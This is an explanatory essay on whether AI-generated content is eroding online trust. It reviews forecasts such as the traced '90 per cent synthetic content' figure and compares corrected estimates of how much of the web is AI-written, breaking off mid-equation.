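# AI-generated content floods and online trust: the evidence for a decade-scale shift

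## What the claim of a coming content crisis says

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Developers train a generative model on a very large body of existing material, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output resembles that material. Users can then generate new material by typing a request, called a prompt. A text model produces its answer one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Most image models start from random noise and turn it, in small steps, into a picture that fits the prompt. Both kinds came into wide public use in 2022, and convincing synthetic speech and video followed within a few years.

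Many people have since predicted that these tools will ruin the internet as a source of information. According to this claim of a coming content crisis, content will become so cheap to make that it will flood search results and social media, and people will stop trusting what they find online, whether it is true or false. The claim combines economics, platform engineering, a judgement about accuracy and a guess about psychology, and a person can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another.

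The economics are the least disputed part. Training a model is expensive, but anyone with access to a finished one pays very little for one more item. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calls this "cost collapse": work that used to need a video editor, a graphic designer or a voice actor now needs a prompt or a template. To see why this changes what people publish, suppose that an article earns two dollars in advertising on average. If a writer charges fifty dollars for it, nobody commissions it. If a model produces it for two cents, it pays to publish the article and ten thousand more like it, even though most of them will find no readers and a few will earn nearly all the money. (The figures are invented. The reasoning holds wherever the cost of an item drops from above its expected income to below it.)

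### How content reaches people

Published content still has to reach readers. Some find it through a search engine, which ranks pages against a query, or in a social media feed, which the platform's software fills with posts likely to hold attention. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about low-grade AI content, describes how a like or a share on an AI-made post counts as a sign of interest and leads to more of the same. Other readers go straight to a site or app they already know. A growing number ask a chatbot, or read the AI summary above the search results, and never open the source pages.

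That last route shifts the job of judging a source from the reader to the model, as Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) point out in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*. It also cuts off the income from clicks that publishers used to depend on. To address this, *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) proposes a market in which publishers would earn money from the pieces of content that AI answers use.

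A flood of AI-generated content can reach people more easily through search and feeds, which regularly show them material from strangers. It is much harder for a stranger to reach someone who opens the same newspaper's site every morning.

### Who publishes in bulk, and why

Advertising is the clearest motive. Website owners earn money from page views, and several platforms pay creators for popular posts. According to Li and Banks, TikTok's rewards programme pays mainly for virality, and in August 2026 its threshold was 100,000 views in the past 30 days. One result is a genre of AI-made melodramas about cats. In one, a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring and then loses his partner to a rich white cat.

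A related use of AI-generated content is to attract search traffic. Digital Watch, in *AI slop's meteoric rise and the impact of synthetic content in 2026*, describes operators who generate thousands of keyword-laden articles within hours, often to collect a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. Mitra and colleagues describe a less visible method, in which language models can imitate users so that fake clicks push a page up the rankings.

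People also use AI-generated content to sell things, sometimes fraudulently. 404 Media reported in July 2026, as part of its *AI Slop* coverage, on a company that marketed supplements with AI-made presenters. It quoted advice to "make your avatar 50 years old" when selling health products to a 50-year-old. Digital Watch describes scammers who invent a disaster, generate pictures of it and ask for donations.

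Political operators differ from commercial ones because they can run at a loss. Verdict's *AI slop is the word of the year* gives the example of CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation with hundreds of websites that pose as Western news outlets and publish AI-generated articles against Ukraine. Such material need not fool anyone. Oxford University Press's *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) applies "slopaganda" to low-quality AI propaganda in general, including obvious absurdities such as Canada geese with human hands and machine guns marching on Lake Ontario. These absurdities are meant to stir a feeling, which leaves fact-checkers little to correct.

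Finally, many people add to the supply of AI text without meaning to cause a flood. A shopkeeper uses a model to draft product descriptions, a researcher to tidy a paragraph written in a second language, and a newsroom to produce a first version. These people matter to the argument because a raw count of AI text includes their work along with the output of content farms.

### Slop, stock, flow and exposure

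AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video made entirely or mostly by a generative model. AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content produced in bulk, usually for clicks or advertising money.

Usage is looser than that. Merriam-Webster defines slop as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence", as reported in Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025). The Cambridge Dictionary's definition requires only very low quality and adds that AI is an especially typical source, so people can produce slop too. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that any sharp boundary exists and instead list typical features: superficial competence with little substance, far less effort than the same thing would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues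 (2025) note in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that some human writing strikes readers as slop, while plenty of AI writing does not. Figures for AI-generated content therefore don't measure how much slop there is, though headlines often treat them as if they did.

AI's share of online content can be measured against the stock, which is everything online at a given date, or the flow, which is everything newly published in a given period. Suppose a website has a million pages, all written by people, and adds 100,000 in a year, half of them AI-generated. AI then accounts for 50 per cent of the year's flow and under 5 per cent of the stock. Both figures are correct, so a writer can choose the first to alarm readers or the second to reassure them.

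Exposure is what people actually see or read. Ten thousand videos that nobody watches add to the flow and the stock without increasing exposure. A single video at the top of a popular feed can increase exposure a lot while adding almost nothing to the flow or the stock.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Online trust is people's willingness to rely on what they find online, whether or not they are right to. The entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whoever is trusted. Philosophers mostly have trust between people in mind, but the distinction applies well enough to online content. People can trust content that is unreliable or distrust content that is reliable.

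Ferrara recounts a case of misplaced trust from early 2024, when fraudsters in Hong Kong used publicly available footage and recordings of a company's senior staff to fake a video meeting. An employee believed the meeting was real and authorised large transfers. A hypothetical case of misplaced distrust would be a county posting a genuine photograph of a broken levee with an evacuation order, and a resident staying at home because they think the picture looks AI-generated.

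So a fall in online trust is not bad in itself. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* says trust is valuable to those who place it only "if it is well-placed", while misplaced trust benefits people who deceive others. If the web has filled up with junk, people who trust it less may be judging it accurately. The serious harm comes when they also stop believing genuine content, such as the levee photograph.

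### The argument in five premises

Warnings about a content crisis usually arrive as one sweeping statement. Ferrara gives about the fullest version, running from cheap production through overwhelmed moderators to a society that discounts digital evidence altogether. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The supply of content rises sharply, because AI makes it cheap.
2. The new supply reaches people.
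3. What reaches them is worse than what they would otherwise have seen, or false, and the filters (search ranking, moderation, editors, reviewers) do not cope.
4. People respond by trusting less, true content included.
5. The loss of trust is large and lasting, and AI is its cause.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). These numbers are an illustration and don't estimate the real odds, but they show that an argument can be doubtful as a whole even when each step sounds likely.

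The supply of content might not rise much if AI mostly replaces writing that people would have done anyway. If a shop used to pay people to write 500 product descriptions and now generates 500 with AI, the total is the same.

Sceptics have pressed hardest on reach. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that attention is finite and that the hard part of spreading misinformation is getting people to see it, which a text generator does not make easier. On this view, the new supply could be vast and mostly unread. They also argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that anyone who wants some can already find it. That point seems to apply less to imitative content and entertainment than to false news. Kommers and colleagues hold that people want more content than humans can supply, especially on subjects too narrow for anyone to have covered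 before. If so, there is unmet demand for entertainment such as cat melodramas, even if there is none for fake election stories.

The premise about quality compares AI content with human writing, which is easy to idealise. Human writers were filling content farms long before 2022, and if AI articles displace material that was just as bad, the average reader loses nothing. Reliable sources can also use the new tools, as Simon and colleagues observe of journalists. Filters sometimes cope with large volumes, too. Spammers send enormous amounts of email, and most inboxes remain usable.

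Mitra and colleagues give the best explanation of how a flood of AI-generated content could make people doubt what is true. When a long, careful article took days to write, its length and care were some evidence that the author had checked the facts carefully. Once anyone can generate a similar article in seconds, readers lose that evidence and can't tell by looking which articles were researched. The fear is that they will then stop trying. A policy adviser quoted in *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a survey of expert opinion, worried that people will "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether". Dishonest people would also benefit, because they could dismiss real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend").

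But people could instead become choosier, relying less on posts from strangers and more on outlets with a track record. Trust would then shift between sources without collapsing. Ferrara himself expects people to rely more on authenticated channels for critical information, which is slightly at odds with the idea that they will discount digital evidence altogether. People could also fail to react and go on believing too much. That would be harmful, as it was in the Hong Kong case, but it would be a different harm from the one the crisis argument predicts.

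Constant warnings about fakes could lower trust on their own, even if hardly anyone saw much AI content. A drop in trust therefore does not confirm the premises about supply, reach and quality.

The easiest mistake in judging the size and cause of the shift is to blame AI for a decline that was already under way. *What we don't understand about trust* (O'Neill, 2013), a public talk given nine years before ChatGPT, started from the commonly heard claim that trust is declining. Oxford University Press chose "post-truth" as its word of the year in 2016. People were worried about trust and truth well before generative AI became a concern, and whatever worried them then may still be affecting trust now.

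### What "decade-scale" requires

A decade-scale shift is a change that lasts for years and is not a reaction to one event. A hoax in the last week of an election campaign might push trust down sharply in that month's survey. If trust has recovered a year later, the drop was not a decade-scale shift.

To show a shift, researchers need to ask comparable groups of people the same question, in the same way, every year, including several years before 2022. If the share of people who trust online news fell by one percentage point every year from 2015 to 2026, the eleven-point decline would be large and lasting, but it would give no particular reason to blame AI tools, because its pace would not have changed when they arrived. A share that held steady until 2022 and then fell every year, in countries with different politics, would be much more suggestive of an AI effect. Definitions differ on how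 far trust must fall to count as a "crisis".

As of the end of 2026, the public has had generative AI tools for about four years. Even perfect data could therefore show only the first part of a decade-long change, and a four-year fall in trust could still reverse in the fifth year.

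## What was forecast, and what had happened by 2026

In the summer of 2016, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center and Elon University asked what would happen to trust online over the next ten years. That period ended in August 2026, so theirs is one of the few forecasts in this field whose end date has passed.

In Pew Research Center's *The Fate of Online Trust in the Next Decade*, 48 per cent of the 1,233 respondents expected trust to grow stronger, 24 per cent expected it to diminish and 28 per cent expected it to stay about the same.

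It is hard to say whether the optimists were right, because the question asked for a single answer covering work, shopping, social connections and the pursuit of knowledge. According to its preamble, more than half of the people online did not yet use the internet for shopping, banking or other important transactions. Someone thinking of banking could fairly count the growth of online banking since then as a sign of trust, although people whose local branch has closed may bank online without trusting it much. Someone thinking of knowledge would look at whether people believe what they read. The same person may well trust a bank's app more than in 2016 and a stranger's video much less.

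It is also unclear whose trust counts. The question was written with the expectation that many more people would come online during the decade. If these newcomers are more trusting than existing users, average trust rises even if nobody changes their mind.

Pew and Elon invited nearly 8,000 people and encouraged them to share the link. About 80 per cent of those who replied said they were based in North America, and Pew warns that the results apply only to the people who answered. The 48 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believed in 2016, though this doesn't affect whether trust later rose. The organisers also suggested topics for respondents to consider, which included health care, education and blockchain but not generative AI.

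### From fake news to the "infocalypse"

A year later, when the phrase "fake news" was in common use, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 1,116 people whether changes designed to reduce the spread of lies would, on balance, improve the information environment over the next ten years. *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* reports that 51% said they would not and 49% said they would.

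This forecast comes due in the summer of 2027, and it will be hard to score too. "Not improved" covers both a web that stays the same and one that gets much worse. The wording also ties improvement to the countermeasures. If platforms start blocking a third of false posts while the number posted doubles, people will see a third more of them than before, even though the blocking helped. One judge could say the changes improved that environment, and another could say it got worse.

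The questions in the 2016 and 2017 canvasses differ too much to support a trend in either direction. The pessimistic share appears to rise from 24 per cent to 51 per cent, but the 2016 figure counts only people who expected a decline. Including those who expected no change makes the comparison fairer and raises the 2016 figure to 52 per cent.

The American technologist Aviv Ovadya told BuzzFeed News in February 2018 that an "infocalypse", or information apocalypse, was coming. He expected software to use public data about people's acquaintances to imitate them convincingly in messages. He also expected "reality apathy", in which people faced with endless fakes give up on working out what is true. Ovadya set no date or threshold, so his warning can't be proved wrong. His prediction about the technology has held up well, since the fraudsters in the Hong Kong video call did something close to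 what he described. But a few convincing frauds don't show that people have become apathetic about what is true.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

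OpenAI was taking a precaution with GPT-2, not predicting harm by a certain date, so the episode does not prove a false alarm, though critics could read it that way. GPT-2 was also a poor test because its longer texts tended to wander off the subject. The kinds of misuse OpenAI feared did appear several years later, including in CopyCop's imitation news sites.

Nina Schick, a political consultant and writer, took up Ovadya's word in her 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. Deepfakes are synthetic audio or video that convincingly shows people saying or doing things they never did. The publisher, Hachette Book Group, told readers that "it will soon be impossible to tell what is real and what isn't". Around the time of the book's release, the marketing publication WARC quoted Schick as expecting synthetic media to be ubiquitous in "five or six years".

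Schick's forecasts about the tools have been largely accurate. In the podcast interview *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she expected that by the end of the decade a YouTuber could make what then took a Hollywood studio. For short clips, this came true years early. Lyu (2026), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, judges in the overview *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that faces, voices and full-body performances improved far beyond what many experts had expected a few years earlier.

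Events have since tested her reasoning about politics. She told Wiblin that the press had been hysterical about deepfakes swinging elections or starting wars. She thought deepfakes had done little political damage so far because older kinds of disinformation already worked well enough and sophisticated fake video was still hard to make. She correctly expected the technical obstacle to disappear, yet the 2024 elections passed without the damage that many had predicted. That suggests the effectiveness of older disinformation mattered more than she allowed, and gives a reason to doubt that better tools will change politics much.

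### Where the 90 per cent figure came from

The most famous forecast about AI content appears in Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by the European Union's police agency. The report cites experts who estimate that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated by ...". Its footnote for the estimate cites Schick's book, although readers might attribute the figure to the more than 80 law-enforcement experts Europol consulted in workshops for the report.

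Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traced the figure to an interview in Schick's book with Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-made video to businesses. He thought AI might be generating up to 90 per cent of all video within as little as three to five years. The forecast attributed to "experts" therefore came from one man with a commercial interest in it, and it covered only video.

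Europol made the forecast much broader by extending it to all online content. It also gave a later date than the book's 2025 (five years from August 2020), possibly because Schick was using other dates elsewhere. An UnHerd article from autumn 2020 gives five to seven years, as does a piece Schick wrote for the accountancy body ICAEW, where she concedes that it may be "an ambitious estimate". By spring 2021 she was calling the forecast "a really punchy stat" and had moved the date to the end of the decade.

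After ChatGPT came out she brought the date forward again, in an interview covered in PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023). Her speaker agency's profile, Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, now credits the book with a prediction for 2030. (It also lists Synthesia among the companies she advises.) Riparbelli has his own recollection, which he gives in Riparbelli (2025), in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*. Side by side, the versions look like this:

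| When | Where | What AI would make | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Schick's book, reporting Riparbelli | Up to 90% of video | Three to five years |
| Autumn 2020 | UnHerd | 90% of online video | Five to seven years |
| April 2021 | Wiblin and Harris | Up to 90% of online audiovisual content | End of the decade |
| 2022 | Europol | As much as 90% of online content | 2026 |
| January 2023 | PetaPixel | 90% of online content | 2025 |
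| October 2025 | Riparbelli, recalling his forecast of 2020 | 95% of internet content | 2025 |
| Undated | Riva Media | Over 90% of online content | 2030 |

Journalists then dropped the hedges. Harrison's headline, *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026*, changed Europol's "may be" to "will be". Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives Europol's estimate as 90 per cent, omitting "as much as". A University of Technology Sydney (UTS) newsletter article (2026) gives the figure as "a staggering 92 percent" in its first paragraph and as 90 per cent further down. Neither Axios nor UTS mentions a correction by Europol, and it is unclear whether Europol revised the claim.

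### How the 90 per cent forecast turned out

Read literally, Europol's statement that "as much as" 90 per cent of content "may" be synthetic could hardly turn out false because, as Reason's writer pointed out, any share from zero to 90 per cent would fit.

Nearly everyone who repeated the figure, though, meant that AI would by now be making around 90 per cent of what is online, and that forecast was wrong. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages sampled in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which used a different sample and method, found AI-generated text on nearly 25 per cent of pages by August. AI's share of new material is higher but still below the forecast. The search-marketing firm Graphite put it at roughly half of new articles, according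 to Axios.

Riparbelli's original forecast was about video, so figures for text don't test it. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* cites the nearest figure, from the video firm Kapwing and NeoMam Studios, who judged 21 per cent of YouTube's short videos to be AI-made. That is far below the forecast 90 per cent, even allowing for a rough measurement of one format on one platform. Riparbelli now says that it is "hard to measure where we are exactly" and that the share will get close to 95 per cent "in the coming years".

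The number might still be defensible under a broad definition of manipulation, but the forecast would then be unimportant. Europol defined synthetic media as media "generated or manipulated" with AI. Phone cameras routinely use AI to sharpen and brighten pictures, so a very large share of online photographs would qualify under a broad definition. People who worry about an information apocalypse are not worried about that kind of editing.

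The UnHerd article went further, predicting that soon "almost everything we see or hear online will be synthetic", and its writer insisted that this was no exaggeration. A reader commented that it was, and six years later the reader is closer to being right.

### What the sceptics predicted in 2023

In the year after ChatGPT's release, many commentators expected generative AI to make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to its targets. Simon, Altay and Mercier made the best-known counter-forecast that same year in *Misinformation reloaded?*, which addressed each fear separately and concluded that all three were overblown.

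Their argument about quantity relied on the limits of attention and demand, and the evidence since then is mixed. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which collects the work of fact-checkers across Europe, counts how many of their articles deal with AI-made or AI-altered falsehoods. In a January brief, EDMO (2026) reported a record share of 16 per cent (252 of 1,605 articles). In a March brief, the share was 17 per cent (211 of 1,253). EDMO's examples included a fake video of "immigrant schoolchildren" harassing a teacher in France.

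AI is now regularly used to make falsehoods, though about five in six fact-checks still don't involve it. Whether the total amount of misinformation has grown can't be determined from these figures, because fact-checkers have limited staff and choose what to examine. A propagandist who once mislabelled an old photograph may also now generate a new one, which would raise AI's share without increasing the amount of misinformation the public sees, roughly as the sceptics would expect.

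Their reply on quality was that improving it would not help misinformation much. As the Oxford Internet Institute summarises the argument, polish may even get in the way of other things that producers want, such as seeming authentic. A shaky phone video can be more believable than a beautifully lit one. They did not predict that fakes would stay crude, and that prediction would have been badly wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which participants took AI-generated text for human writing 77 per cent of the time, and another in which listeners took AI voices for real speakers 80 per cent of the time.

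This is a reasonable point about propaganda, but it is weaker now that a model can generate the shaky phone video too. It also doesn't apply to fraud, since a crude fake would presumably not have fooled the employee in Hong Kong.

The sceptics' third reply, on personalisation, was that generative AI does little to improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person, and that targeted messages persuade few people because most recipients ignore them. This fits political advertising well but chatbots poorly, because someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate has started the conversation, is reading the answer and may already have told it a good deal about themselves. The sceptics were right in 2023 that nobody had shown a large effect from personalised AI persuasion, but their explanation does not cover these conversations, which have become an ordinary use of the technology.

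The sceptics were most clearly right about elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 had not happened. They were assessing their own forecast, but ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, reported a separate study that reached a similar conclusion about that year's European Parliament elections.

Still, "overblown" is about as hard to score as "infocalypse", because the three authors named no level of harm that would have proved them wrong. They were also writing about misinformation, so neither the flood of cat melodramas nor deepfake sexual abuse counts against them. The International AI Safety Report cites studies finding that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online are pornographic. These videos can humiliate the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake, a harm not covered by the debate over whether the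 public will believe false news.

### Forecasts for the 2030s

Most of the forecasts still open have the same faults as the old ones. Every year the World Economic Forum asks experts to rate global risks by their likely severity. In its January 2024 report, misinformation and disinformation ranked first over two years and fifth over ten. The ranking is a useful record of what worried people, but it can't be checked as a forecast, because even if misinformation is a serious problem in 2034, nobody will be able to say whether it is the fifth most serious or the ninth.

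In Tech Newsday's *AI content to dominate online landscape by 2030* (2023), Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies makes a bolder prediction that AI will generate 99 to 99.9 per cent of online content by 2025 to 2030 if GPT-3 "gets loose". He doesn't define "gets loose", so if the share is far lower in 2030, he can say that the condition was never met.

Stat Significant describes a scenario in which all online video is synthetic ten years from now, and grants that this "may well be true". The scenario can be tested in 2036, when a single genuine home video online would refute it.

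The 2030 version of the 90 per cent claim is the easiest to test, once it is clear whether it means everything online or only new material. In Pew's July 2026 sample, about 90 in every 100 pages showed no significant signs of AI. If those pages all stay up, AI can reach 90 per cent of everything online only if the 100 pages become 900 and AI writes every addition. The web would have to grow ninefold in four years while people stopped publishing. For Shoup's 99 per cent, it would have to grow ninetyfold. Deleting old pages would make both targets easier to reach, but not by enough to make them likely. A 90 per cent share of new articles is much less far-fetched, since Graphite's estimate is already around half.

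## How much online content is made with AI

The estimates that are evidence against the 90 per cent forecast also vary, from Pew's 10 per cent of pages to Graphite's half of new articles. This is mostly because the researchers counted different pages, and partly because they handled detection software's errors differently.

### From flagged pages to an estimate

To estimate how much of the web is AI-written, researchers run a detector on each page in a random sample. Most of the samples below come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives a large part of the public web about once a month.

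Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples to tell human writing from AI writing. The company Pangram sells one that appears in most of these studies, and offers a smaller version, Open Pangram, for free. Other detectors, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to write predictable prose. Both kinds make mistakes. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of mostly machine-written websites, reports that its Binoculars-based tool misjudged a site that hosts the Bible. The Bible appears so often in training data that models can easily predict its wording.

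Because of such errors, the share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. Getting from one to the other takes four quantities:

- *q* is the share of sampled pages that the detector flags.
- *p* is the share that really contain AI text, which is what researchers want to know.
- *Se*, the sensitivity, is the share of AI pages that the detector flags.
- *Sp*, the specificity, is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves alone.

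The flagged pages consist of the AI pages it catches plus the human pages it flags by mistake, so *q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*). Solving for *p* gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 12 per cent of a sample, and that it flags 80 per cent of AI pages and correctly leaves 98 per cent of human ones unflagged. Then the estimated share of AI pages is *p* = (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.78, or about 12.8 per cent. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 128 contain AI text, and the detector flags 103 of them. It also flags 17 of the 872 human pages, for a total of 120.

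If the same detector flags only 2 per cent of pages, the top of the fraction becomes 0.02 + 0.98 − 1 = 0, so the estimate is zero. A detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of human pages will flag 20,000 in a million pages that people wrote, so reporting the raw figure would mean reporting AI content where there was none.

Specificity is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can run the detector on pages from before ChatGPT and treat every flag as an error. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because researchers have to generate the test texts themselves, and these may be easier to detect than what people actually publish. The estimate depends heavily on sensitivity. If the detector in the example detected only half of AI pages, the same 12 per cent flag rate would imply that about 21 per cent of pages contained AI text.

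### A sample of five million pages

The most careful attempt at this correction so far is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which appeared in October 2026. Its team, mainly from the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley, used 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They sampled up to 20,000 domains (registered site names such as example.org) from each snapshot, including enough heavily linked sites, which a simple random draw would mostly miss. They then picked pages at random within each domain, 5.1 million in all, and reweighted the results to represent all archived pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

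Open Pangram scored all the pages, and Binoculars scored only those containing English. To measure false alarms, the team used the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any pages were AI-made. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages in them and 28.5 per cent of the pages that combined English with another language, so its scores would overstate AI use without a correction. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. As a check, the team ran 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages through Pangram's commercial product, which flagged two.

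To measure how often the detectors missed AI text, the team tested them on collections of texts known to be AI-made. On one large English collection, each detector caught about 72 per cent of the texts. Open Pangram caught only 36 per cent of the AI texts in other languages, so the non-English estimates depend much more on the correction. The team made the correction with a statistical model that applies the same logic separately to pages of different languages, lengths, domain types and positions in the web's network of links, rather than using one pair of error rates for all pages.

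An estimated 23.6 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised, so the figure does not measure how much of the web AI wrote unaided. The share was 32.8 per cent for English-only pages, 20.2 per cent for bilingual pages and 17.0 per cent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 per cent on .com domains and 14.6 per cent on .org, but only about 6 per cent on .gov and .edu. The share was about twice as high on pages of 300 words or more as on pages under 150 words, though detectors are less reliable on short texts, which may explain part of the difference. AI text was also more common on sites that few other sites link to.

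The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

The team gives a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent around its overall figure, which is narrower than the evidence supports. Its model lets the detectors' error rates change only once, after 2021. No large set of web pages from 2023 onwards is known to be human-written, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or more false alarms. On a small pilot sample, the team let the false-alarm rate vary freely over time. The estimated final share then ranged from 9 to 22 per cent, and the share fell towards the end of the series.

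That pilot is poor evidence that AI text declined, because an error rate that can drift freely will account for almost any trend. But it does show that the headline figure depends on an assumption about the detector, as the team acknowledges. The second detector, Binoculars, is a weaker check than it seems, so in practice the estimate rests on Open Pangram. Binoculars was close to useless on real web pages and confirmed only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged.

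### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Pew Research Center used the same archive and detector to get its 10 per cent figure for July 2026. The other study's figure for English-only pages a month later is more than three times as high.

Most of the gap comes from which pages each study counts. The larger study stripped out menus, footers and login boxes, and dropped any page with fewer than 500 characters left. Across all its snapshots, 58 per cent of archived pages met this minimum. Pew's published method has no such minimum, so its total includes near-empty pages, which can hardly ever be counted as AI-written. If 58 per cent of English pages also meet the minimum, and none of the dropped pages contains AI text, then 32.8 per cent of the remaining pages equals 19 per cent of all English pages.

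The two teams also ran the detector on different text. According to its methodology, Pew Research Center used the whole body text of each page, while the other team used only the main text. An AI-written article surrounded by a long human-written menu would probably get a lower score under Pew's approach.

The two teams also set the detector differently. Open Pangram scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Pew counted pages that scored 0.2 or higher, a cut-off it chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial product. That setting flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other team's setting flagged 4.5 per cent of its early English-only pages. Pew's approach was apparently stricter, producing fewer false alarms and presumably missing more AI text.

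Finally, Pew reported the raw share of flagged pages. Correcting for detection errors would raise its figure from 10 per cent only to about 13, assuming a specificity of 99 per cent and a sensitivity of 72 per cent. This is a rough estimate because those rates come from the other study.

An appendix to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13 to 19 per cent of pages if the team counted every English page, as Pew did. The appendix says this range "brackets" Pew's result, but that result, 10 per cent, is below the range. The choice of pages therefore explains most of the gap. The stricter setting is the most likely explanation for the rest, though neither team has tested it. Language could also explain part of the difference. If Pew's sample included bilingual pages, its result should be compared with about 28 per cent rather than 33.

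Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The higher one is the better estimate of how often a page with something to read on it contains AI text, while Pew's is the better estimate of how much of the whole English-language archive shows signs of AI. The two studies also agree on the pattern across domains. In Pew's samples from the first half of 2026, the share was 9.4 per cent on .com, 4.6 per cent on .org and about 1 per cent on .edu and .gov.

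Pew also found that 35 per cent of the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that they are not a random subset. Pew finds it somewhat reassuring that *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also arrived at 35 per cent, for new websites in mid-2025. The match is probably partly luck, because Pew's dated pages were published over more than three years.

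### About half of new articles

The highest well-known estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a company that sells search marketing. The study covers 55,400 English-language articles and list-style posts from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors for each one, and counted an article as AI-generated when most of its text was AI-written or AI-assisted.

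AI's share of new articles reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent within two. It then levelled off, at 49.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

Graphite has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI articles and search, but it published its detectors' error rates, which are low. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT. They missed about 1 per cent of 6,000 test articles that Graphite generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting for the average error rates lowers the estimated share of AI articles only from 49.9 to 49.6 per cent, if those rates hold for real articles.

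Graphite tested its detectors on articles that came straight from a model, so the results may not hold for AI drafts that a person has reworked, which it did not test. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that people also use AI to outline, draft or rewrite. If the detectors miss many of these articles, the true share made with AI is above half.

The selection of pages, by contrast, probably inflates the estimate. Graphite kept only pages with a hidden tag that marks them as articles for search engines. Site owners who want search traffic have the most reason both to add that tag and to publish cheap text in bulk. Some paywalled sites also block Common Crawl, as Axios noted of Graphite's earlier study, so the archive underrepresents professional journalism. "Half of new articles" is therefore a fair description of openly available, search-friendly English articles,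 but weak evidence about everything else people publish.

The study by He and Govindan seems at first to confirm the plateau. They judged whole websites from 15 pages each, and tried to exclude sites where people write the text and use AI only to polish it. Among sites that first appeared in the archive in late 2022, 2.0 per cent were mostly machine-written. The share rose to 25.0 per cent for early 2025, then fell to 20.9 per cent for early 2026.

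But the slip may well have occurred because He and Govindan's tool misses newer AI-made sites. Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, and the tool recognised none of the 67 sites they generated with the new builder. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. With Pangram's commercial detector in place of Binoculars, the tool identified all 67 Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000 instead of about $300. Graphite could afford commercial detectors because their makers let it use them, which makes its plateau more believable than He and Govindan's.

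### Can the flow be flat while the stock speeds up?

Graphite measured the flow and found it flat. The larger web study measured the stock and found it rising ever faster. A short equation shows why these results sit awkwardly together:

*ds/dt* = *r*(*f* − *s*)

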